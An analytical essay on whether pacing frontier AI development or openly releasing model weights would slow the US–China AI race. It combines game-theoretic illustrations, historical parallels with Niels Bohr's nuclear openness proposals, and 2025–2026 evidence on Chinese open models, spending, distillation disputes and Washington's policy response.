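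Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But according to Business Standard, Pachocki didn't name an initial limit or a starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he also didn't specify who would verify the milestone. The first reports mentioned no commitment from any other developer. For now, the OpenAI scores he published may be more useful than the proposed limit, because they give competitors information that companies normally keep secret.

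### How large a lead is enough?

Even if American companies agreed on a limit, they would still face Amodei's condition that they not slow down by more than their lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would seem large enough to allow a slowdown. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better.

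Qian attributes this partly to a habit of treating every Chinese strength as a sign that China is catching up. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though commentators also point to prominent researchers who have returned to China. Qian concludes that fear has more influence than measurements of the gap between the two countries' models.

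Her objection can be stated as a simple formula. If the United States is *L* months ahead and wants to stay at least *M* months ahead, the most it can slow down is

*L* − *M*

Amodei treats *M* as close to zero when he warns about being overtaken. If officials raise *M* whenever *L* grows, the answer stays at zero no matter how far ahead they are.

The American lead is probably too small to allow the delay Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers did not slow down, a 6.5-month lead would last 13 months. The Americans would make 6.5 months of progress in that time, so they would gain 6.5 months for safety work, about half the shortest delay Amodei mentions.

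But Chinese developers probably would slow down. They learn from American models and published methods, and copy techniques that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that without this advantage China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If that whole gap were available, it would cover Amodei's extra year but not a second. The estimate is uncertain, and Chinese developers would benefit less from following as they caught up and had to work out more for themselves. ChinaTalk still concludes that limits on American compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

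Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more confident, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers this a more important advantage than a few months of research, since more compute lets a country run more experiments at once, and more AI workers if it needs them. He notes that the advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. If four equal companies shared the American total, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project. The advantage also depends on export controls that might fail.

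These estimates answer part of Qian's objection, since they suggest that the United States could slow down somewhat without falling behind. They don't show that it would choose to. The officials who describe the American lead as large also refuse to give up any of it by slowing down. Some of them may want to reach superintelligence first because they expect it to bring a decisive advantage, and a long lead makes reaching it first more likely.

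Another difficulty, specific to Amodei's plan, is that one way to lengthen the lead is to advance American AI faster, including by using AI to improve AI, which is the development that made him want to slow down. Chip controls and better security avoid that problem, but they would take time to work, and he thinks the danger could be less than a year away. An American government that took pacing seriously could decide now how many months of lead it needs to keep and commit to using the rest to work on safety.

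## Why might open release slow the race?

Most plans for pacing AI assume that the leader keeps its lead and uses some of that time for safety work. Open release would give up the lead. If the leading developers published the weights of their best models, a rival could catch up by downloading them, and being a few months ahead would be much less of an advantage.

There are three arguments that open release would slow the race. Secrecy makes rivals afraid of each other, and open release reduces it. A free model removes the profit from building a slightly better one. A lead is also less worth racing for if rivals can copy it. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while the others hold.

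### Secrecy and fear

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that secrecy pushed nations into arms races. After he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, British officials told him about the Anglo-American bomb project. The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb* recounts how he then tried to persuade Western leaders to inform their Soviet allies. In July 1944 he warned President Franklin Roosevelt that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. Roosevelt gave him a long interview in August, but a month later Roosevelt and Winston Churchill decided to keep the secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Moscow already knew about the project from its spies inside it, so the secrecy only damaged trust.

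In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr wrote that the fear of being left behind had led several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. A government that cannot see its rival's laboratories has to guess what is in them, and it is safer to guess too high. Bohr proposed an "open world" in which every country would have access to information about the others' science, industry and military preparations. He thought the countries with a lead should make the offer, since they had the most valuable information to share. Even a refusal would do some good, because it would suggest that the government refusing lacked confidence in its own cause. But he warned that an offer made when one side's preparations were far advanced could look like coercion.

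American policy briefly moved in this direction. Robert Oppenheimer, in *The Open Mind*, listed "the complete abolition of secrecy" among the essential elements of the Baruch Plan. The plan failed. Bohr's letter did not appear in Russian until October 1985, according to Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985).

The Soviet Union did open up soon afterwards. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, with exposing Soviet nuclear-weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, and members of Congress visited the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. Von Hippel argues that these steps helped end the nuclear arms race. They may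 have, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the change of leader.

Ashutosh Jogalekar and Charles Oppenheimer, Robert's grandson, are among those who have applied this early nuclear thinking to AI. Chinese officials who can download and test an American model don't have to guess what it can do.

However, published weights reveal far less than Bohr wanted governments to reveal. They show what one finished model can do, but not whether its developer has a better one, how many chips the country's armed forces control or what they use them for. If American companies published last year's models and kept this year's secret, the Chinese government would still have reason to fear a secret American lead. Bohr also thought nations were unlikely to make such concessions without a guarantee of common security in return, and neither a company that publishes its weights nor its government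 gets one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which is in some ways closer to Bohr's idea because the evaluators would see plans and unreleased models, although they would not work for a rival government.

### Taking the profit out of a better model

The economic argument is that if a free model already does most of what customers need, they will pay a closed developer only for what its model adds.

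Suppose a model costing *c* billion dollars to train is worth 10√*c* billion to its customers. A developer with no free rival can charge the full value, so its profit is 10√*c* − *c* billion. Each extra dollar of training adds less revenue than the one before, and at *c* = 25 it adds one dollar. The developer therefore spends 25 billion, earns 50 billion in revenue and makes a profit of 25 billion.

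Now suppose someone gives away a model that cost *x* billion to train. Customers already have 10√*x* of value for nothing, so the closed developer's profit becomes

10√*c* − 10√*x* − *c*

Because the new term does not depend on *c*, it lowers the profit without changing which budget is best. The developer therefore either spends 25 billion as before or stays out.

| Cost of the best free model (illustration, billions of dollars) | Closed developer's best budget | Revenue | Profit |
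|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 6.25 | 25 or nothing | 25 or nothing | 0 |
| 9 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

If the free model cost 4 billion to train, the developer still spends 25 billion on its own model and makes a profit of 5 billion. It would lose money by training any model if the free one cost more than 6.25 billion. A free model that cost 6.25 billion is half as valuable to customers as the one the developer would have built. Open release therefore deters a closed developer only when the free model is fairly close to the frontier. A weaker free model reduces the developer's profit without slowing it down.

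The expectation of a free release can also deter a developer from training a better model. Suppose a developer has a model worth 10 billion to customers and is considering training a new one for 25 billion. With no free rival, the upgrade would raise its revenue from 10 billion to 50 billion, which easily covers the cost. But suppose everyone expects a free model worth 40 billion to appear halfway through the period. The new model would then earn 25 billion in the first half and 5 billion in the second, while the old one would earn 5 billion and then nothing. The upgrade would add only 25 billion, exactly what it costs, so the developer would gain nothing from it. If the free model were expected any earlier, the upgrade would lose money.

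The illustration has only one closed developer, but two with equally good models would undercut each other and might have thin profits even without a free rival. It also leaves out the cost of running models and treats all customers alike, though a hospital may pay heavily for a small improvement that a student wouldn't notice. The American think tank CNAS (2026) sees significant uncertainty about how much of the market "good enough" models will capture. Free models well behind the frontier could hurt closed developers if "good enough" models capture most of the market, but not if most of the money is in the hardest tasks.

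Someone also has to pay for a free model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that developers may publish their work to cut their own costs or win price-conscious customers, as well as for the altruistic reasons people often cite. For instance, a company that sells cloud computing gains when people have more models to run. Such companies may be willing to fund a model good enough to attract users, but they have less reason to spend what it would take to reach the frontier.

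Critics of the economic argument doubt that developers respond so predictably to profit. People who found AI companies tend to be unusually confident of success, so thin profits may take years to discourage them. In the meantime, a strong free model might make them hurry to stay ahead. A developer that wants the prestige of having the best model will release its next one sooner if a rival's free model overtakes it, even if it would prefer slower progress.

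It is also unclear whether less profit means slower progress. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws on an old debate in economics about whether companies need a temporary monopoly to make research worthwhile. A rule that made all developers publish might reduce their spending on research. But it would also spare them from repeating one another's work, and they would still have reasons to do research, such as attracting talented staff who want to publish. Bostrom cannot say which effect would be larger. He thinks a single developer that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress, since others could use its results and its rivals would keep most of their incentive to invest.

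### A lead that rivals can copy

A rival that steals a model's weights can quickly end the developer's lead. The threat of theft makes winning the race less valuable and losing it less frightening, because the winner would not have the model to itself for long. Better security therefore has the side effect of making first place more valuable and second place worse. Open release does the opposite by giving everyone the winner's model.

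In the earlier race illustration, a lone racer got 4 and the side left behind got 0. If copying moves one point from the lone racer to the other side and changes nothing else, they get 3 and 1. Racing alone is then worth 3 if all goes well, the same as mutual restraint, so any risk of catastrophe makes restraint the better choice for each side when the other holds back.

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races (illustration) | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed without copying | With copying |
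|---|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough | 68% |
| 20% | 62% | 31% |

Copying turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each government prefers to hold back if the other does, when the risk is 5 per cent. When the risk is 20 per cent, copying halves how confident a government must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. Roussel and colleagues get results in the same direction from a more detailed model.

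*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the extreme case, in which every laboratory in a country publishes its findings at once. Because they all work from the same frontier, a laboratory that makes a discovery advances its competitors as far as itself. Its actions don't change its chance of winning, so it has no reason to go faster than the group as a whole would choose. In the paper's example with three laboratories, ending the contest between them by other means would leave 0.33 per cent of their effort in research, while full openness would reduce this to 0.06 per cent. Figures this small depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the direction of the effect is clear. In the model, a delay before publication gives the laboratory a head start, which restores part of the contest.

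A delay in release matters most for superintelligence. If a new system could give its owner a decisive advantage within weeks, a rival that received the weights six months later would already have lost. Rivals would also need chips to run the weights. The United States has much more AI compute than China, so it could run far more copies of the same model. Bostrom expects that computing power and data would account for most of the remaining differences if everyone had the same algorithms. Rivals might then stop competing over secret methods and compete harder for chips and electricity, much as the superpowers competed over warheads after SALT I limited missile launchers.

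This reasoning shows a tension in Amodei's plan, which combines a slower pace with stronger measures against theft. If those measures worked, China would have more reason to fear coming second. Developers still have a reason to protect their models, because a stolen model could end up with people who take fewer precautions than its makers. The illustration leaves out that danger by keeping the risk of catastrophe the same however many people have a copy.

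### When the prize is not money

The economic argument is weaker for governments because they don't race mainly for revenue. A government may believe that the first country to get far enough ahead will dominate the rest economically or militarily. A free model that eliminates a company's profit doesn't make that dominance less attractive.

Open release also makes it cheaper to compete for first place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values first place at 400 billion dollars but believes it is so far behind that spending 60 billion would give it at most a 10 per cent chance of winning. The expected gain is at most 40 billion, so it stays out of the race and looks for other ways to protect itself. Then a foreign company publishes a model close to the frontier. The government's researchers study it and save 40 billion dollars of work. The same chance of winning now costs 20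 billion, so the government joins the race.

A free model would save money for a company or government that was behind. It would also take away many of the company's customers, but the government would lose few or none. Free models could therefore weaken the commercial race and strengthen the one between states.

Whether they did so would depend on how much copying also reduced the value of coming first. In the example, the government would stay out again if it expected copying to reduce that value below 200 billion. A single release would probably not convince it. It would have to believe that whoever came first would publish the winning model too, and a government that trusted its rival that much would have little reason to race.

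### A closer race

Bostrom's main worry is that openness brings competitors closer together. A developer can stop to make its system safe only if it has a comfortable lead. He gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system is finished. A developer that was eight months ahead could do this work and still be first. If open release had cut its lead to one month, it would have to choose between doing the safety work and staying ahead. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system perform worse, such as one that makes it run a hundred times more slowly.

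Openness also increases the number of developers near the frontier, and with it the chance that at least one goes ahead without precautions. If each of three developers independently had a 90 per cent chance of waiting until its system was safe, there would be a 73 per cent chance that all of them waited. With ten developers, the chance would fall to 35 per cent.

Bostrom accepts that openness could also slow the race. Developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, and they should find it easier to cooperate. But they must believe that the winner will share. A developer could publish freely now, while its models are fairly harmless, and stop when they become dangerous. That would avoid some of the harm from a close race, since rivals would probably have learned today's methods by then anyway. But a policy that the developer can reverse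 is not a credible promise to share the benefits of winning, so it would not give rivals a reason to slow down.

A company that promises openness can later change course, as OpenAI did. When it began in 2015, its founders presented openness as a defence against anyone gaining sole control of AI. One founder, Elon Musk, said he wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Within a few years, OpenAI had stopped publishing the weights of its best models. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on an American promise of openness would surely take that change into account.

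Bostrom therefore distinguishes between kinds of openness. He thinks developers should share safety methods, and he generally welcomes openness about their goals and governance, which can build trust without helping a rival catch up. He is much more worried about sharing source code and scientific methods. His analysis is from 2017, before large language models, and he calls its conclusions tentative. But his point about the leader's freedom to pause applies directly to Amodei's pacing plan.

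### Knowing where rivals stand

Bohr thought that rivals who could see each other's work would be less afraid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

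Armstrong and colleagues compare situations where no team knows any team's skill, including its own, where each team knows only its own, and where every team knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following risks of disaster.

| Two teams (calculated from the paper's formulas) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
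|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Medium enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Medium enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' skill. A team that knows nothing must choose one level of safety for all circumstances, and if skill matters a lot, cutting corners would rarely change the result. A team that knows its rival is close behind can see that cutting corners will decide the race. Only the last row partly favours openness. There, enmity is moderate and skill matters little, and full information is safer than letting each team know only its own skill.

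Adding competitors raises the risk in most cases. With high enmity and *μ* at 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent if the teams have no information, and from 42 to 67 per cent if they have full information.

The model also shows what happens when open release helps a laggard catch up. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's level of safety is

*s* = lead / *e*

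up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.5 ahead of a bitter enemy, with *e* at 1, chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If open release shrinks the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology can also build trust, which would reduce *e*. But if the lead shrinks to a fifth of its former size, enmity must also fall to a fifth, from 1 to 0.2, just to bring the risk back to where it started.

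*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind leads to unsafe choices. If so, a free model that helps laggards catch up might make them more careful, even as it leaves the leader less room for caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, more careful laggards would not help much, because only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

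Much of the disagreement with Bohr comes from what the two sides assume about agreements. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot negotiate. Each knows that the others will race to the end, so it uses information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Bohr wanted information so that governments could stop racing, and an inspector checking a treaty needs much the same information. Knowing a rival's position could therefore be essential to an agreement, even if it is dangerous without one. The United States and China also could not return to complete ignorance, because companies publish their models' test results and each country's researchers have a fair idea of the other's capabilities.

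### Who would publish?

These arguments all require the leading developers to release their models openly, and game theory suggests that they are the least likely to. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model an AI race in which each team, which could be a company or a country, decides whether to open its model. A team that opens its model benefits from outsiders, who may fix bugs, build extensions or come to work for it. Its competitors also benefit, because they can study the model and build on it. The paper assumes that the winner takes all, so each team cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best competitor.

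Under those assumptions, a team publishes its model only if it gains at least as much from the release as its best competitor does. For example, suppose a leader has 100 points of progress and a laggard has 60 (invented numbers). If the laggard publishes, it might gain 5 points from outside help, while the leader, which has little to learn from the laggard's model, gains 1. The gap shrinks from 40 to 36, so the laggard publishes. If the leader publishes, it also gains 5 points, but the laggard might gain 20. The gap shrinks from 40 to 25, so the leader keeps its model closed.

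Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that if every team starts out closed, those far behind are the most likely to switch to open release. If the game also lets teams open their models partially, for instance by publishing only the weights, there is always at least one stable outcome, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice.

The model is limited by its assumptions that everyone knows how much each team would gain from each release and that the gains from separate releases simply add up. It also leaves out safety. The paper measures outcomes by total scientific progress, so a release that speeds everyone up counts as a success. The model can help explain when teams publish, but not whether publishing slows the race.

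Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on voluntary release. In the profit illustration, a free model deterred a closed developer only if it came fairly close to the frontier, yet the teams with the most reason to publish are furthest from it. Laggards may get near enough if they learn quickly from the leaders. The leader in the example would need a benefit worth at least 15 points to offset the advantage it lost by publishing. A government could offer money or lighter regulation, but one that wanted its own country to stay ahead would have the same reason as the company to keep the model closed.

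## What has open release done to the race so far?

Most of the strongest open models since January 2025 have come from Chinese companies that were behind their closed American rivals, which roughly fits the model by Mladenovic and colleagues. Their releases are an imperfect test of whether openness slows the race. If it does, closed developers should be spending less, governments should be less alarmed about each other, and rivals should be less interested in gaining a lead. By December 2026, spending had risen steeply, the US government was more alarmed, and American politicians had begun to treat open models as another contest to win.

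### Llama and the Chinese army

Before 2025 the leading open models were American, and Meta's Llama was the best known. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could not take back weights people had already downloaded.

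The army probably gained little from this. The researchers had adapted an old model using about 100,000 records of military dialogue, very little data by the field's standards. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Both countries' armed forces now had access to the same family of models, but this did not reduce either's interest in having a better one.

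### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. The model came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models on sale, at a much lower price. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, which cost the company almost $600 billion in market value. Investors seemed to accept a version of the economic argument for open release, that developers might not need so many chips if a cheap open model was nearly as good as the best. The shares recovered within months.

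President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman praised the model and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning release them sooner. Altman's is only one remark, but it fits the critics' worry that a strong free model makes the leader hurry.

R1 also led other Chinese companies to release more open models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main platform for publishing open models, counted no releases there from the search company Baidu in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Baidu's chief executive had advocated closed models but gave way under competitive pressure.

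The Trump administration responded by backing open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". The following month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019, but kept its best models closed.

In mid-2026 two Chinese releases narrowed the gap again. Zhipu published GLM-5.2, and in July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said K3 looked almost as good as the best American models. Many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos models, which are especially capable at hacking. But Chan wrote in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that this level might now be "around the corner".

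### The July letter

Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, Meta and SpaceX.

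The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and help defenders against cyberattacks. Their stated aim was American leadership, and they did not present openness as a way to end the race with China. They warned that restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied ever wanting a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has. In his statement for Anthropic, he argued that open release was irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. This possibility also limits Bohr's argument when people apply it to published weights.

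Commercial interests explain part of the split. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit this pattern neatly, but OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter included no request for anyone to publish a frontier model.

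### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed a good deal. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. By October 2025 it estimated an average gap of about three months, using a combined index of capabilities. Hugging Face's report for autumn 2026 puts the gap at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix.

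These averages hide large differences between tasks. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent, and the best model solved 74 per cent. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task on average, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. But Phoenix reports that on a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent, and most of the other open models scored below 10. A customer who needs routine code therefore has little reason to pay for a closed model, but a research laboratory still has a strong reason to do so.

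ChinaTalk estimates a somewhat larger gap, with China six to seven months behind the United States. All of these estimates leave out unreleased models.

### Who uses them?

Chinese models lead most counts of open-model use, but the counts measure different things. A Stanford analysis of all Hugging Face downloads, reported by The Decoder, put China slightly ahead of the United States. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, a Turkish article on Hugging Face's spring figures, gives larger shares for large language models alone. The Stanford shares are lower partly because about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

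Another measure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens they process. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* gives recent OpenRouter figures alongside an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, of websites and apps.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | American share |
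|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads of large language models from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Latest week as of 3 December 2026 | 73% | 19% |
| Visits to American and Chinese AI websites | August 2025 | Under 10% | Over 90% |
| Downloads of AI apps | July to September 2026 | Not given | 81% |

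Download counts are a poor measure of the race to build the most capable models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 per cent, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as covered by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Automated systems also download small models repeatedly, which inflates their download counts.

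OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its figures probably exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. The figures also measure tokens rather than revenue. If an American token cost ten times as much as a Chinese one, the American models' 19 per cent of tokens would bring in about 72 per cent of the revenue from both countries' models on OpenRouter.

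### Spending has kept rising

Around the time of R1's release, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $320 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, but they spent about $410 billion. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In July, the month of Kimi K3's release, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

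American companies' continued investment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the economic argument. In the earlier illustration, a closed developer could make no profit once a free model was half as valuable to customers as its own. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. If capability and value were the same thing, the American companies should have stopped investing by now.

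A small gap in capability can mean a large gap in value, though, because some customers will pay heavily for the last 10 per cent. The market has also grown fast enough to make up for lower prices. According to UA.News, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while the average price of a token fell by 83 per cent. Customers' total spending therefore rose 7.6-fold. These figures include both open and closed models and leave out free use, so they don't show how much open release contributed to the fall in prices or the rise in demand.

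Capital spending is also a poor measure of how much closed developers spend on better models. The data centres it pays for also run open models for paying customers, so Amazon and Microsoft can gain from a popular free model even if it takes business from OpenAI. Open release may therefore have increased some of this spending. Training spending at OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better measure, but outsiders have only rough estimates of it. Neither company has publicly cited free competition as a reason to slow down. When Amodei proposed a slower pace in September, he cited the danger of the technology.

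The low prices of open models may still hurt the closed developers later. Axios warns that they could reduce profits at OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to sell shares to the public. Long Yue, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS that found about 60 per cent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Many send only the hardest work to the most expensive models. If investors came to expect most customers to do this, they might provide less money for the next generation of models.

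### Washington grows more alarmed

Open release has worried American officials, although it was supposed to calm governments by letting them see what their rivals had. Since R1, officials have been able to download and test the best Chinese models. They learned that China was closer than they had thought, which is frightening to a government that wants a lead.

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating Chinese models. They published their findings on 20 November with a press release titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) compares the models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and the government later spent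 billions of dollars removing it.

The committees' main complaint is that open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make the rest of the world rely on Chinese technology. They say China has already begun to profit from it. Three American companies told the committees how they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and the coding company Cursor built its main model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

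Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific security risks because it warns of problems that ordinary tests might miss, which any AI system could have. He thinks the companies were taking sensible precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats all model output as untrusted. He considers the commercial danger larger, because American developers may be unable to compete with Chinese models that are good enough and far cheaper.

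The US government had already banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, in an order made public in October, and the Commerce Department had announced a rule in November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists further steps that the two committee chairmen want, including a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and their removal from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

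Closed models have also caused alarm. In June the government restricted foreigners' access to two closed Anthropic models, including Fable 5. The Next Web calls the restriction the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide for a time. Officials who fear a model's capabilities will try to control it whether it is open or closed, but they have no comparable way to withdraw K3.

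### The dispute over distillation

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of using distillation to build their free models with capabilities taken from American ones. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

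In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American companies, as MeriTalk reported. According to Yeni Şafak, the November congressional report says Chinese developers used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect the American models' outputs. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

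Amodei similarly says that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. Chan accepts that distillation is a problem but doubts that it could account for a gap as small as the one between K3 and the best American models. He also credits Chinese talent and investment. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much distillation contributed, because Amodei's company loses business to the models he describes and the committees put some of their evidence in a classified annex.

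If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, an American company that trains a better model also helps to train the free models that compete with it. The company then has good reason to limit access and reveal less about how its model reasons. Free models would therefore make the leaders more secretive, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. If Chan is right, restricting access would not widen the gap much, and the United States would have less to gain from secrecy.

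The signatories of the July letter asked the government not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and to deal with theft through specific laws and contracts. Amodei agreed. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones, with permission, because the weights are public. Most of the American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese models. Wallstreetcn's headline about this described the Americans as copying China's homework.

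### A race to lead in openness

Few people in Washington have concluded from this that a lead in AI is no longer worth having, and many now want the United States to lead in open models too. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American focus on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Uren argues that the United States should build up its own open models instead of "just throwing sand in the gears" of China's.

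In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two House committees have proposed a national initiative that would give developers of American open models public computing power and shared testing facilities. Meanwhile, Amazon has released its first open model, Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron series, and new open models from Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines have drawn many users.

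Chinese state media also describe openness as a contest. Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* reports that Qwen had three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. It quotes observers who say China has moved beyond catching up and now sets standards for everyone else.

A race to release open models could still be safer than a race to build secret ones, since each side would know more about the other. But both races are happening at once. Moonshot and Zhipu have published their flagship models, while OpenAI and Google release some open models and keep their best ones closed.

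### Other explanations

Nobody can know what would have happened by 2026 if DeepSeek had kept R1 to itself. American spending might have risen faster, because closed developers would have faced less competition and earned more from each new model. U.S. officials might have been more alarmed if they had known of a strong Chinese model only through spies. Supporters of openness could point out that the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI two months after K3's release. A smaller gap may have made dominance seem less achievable and talks more worthwhile, though neither government gave that as its reason.

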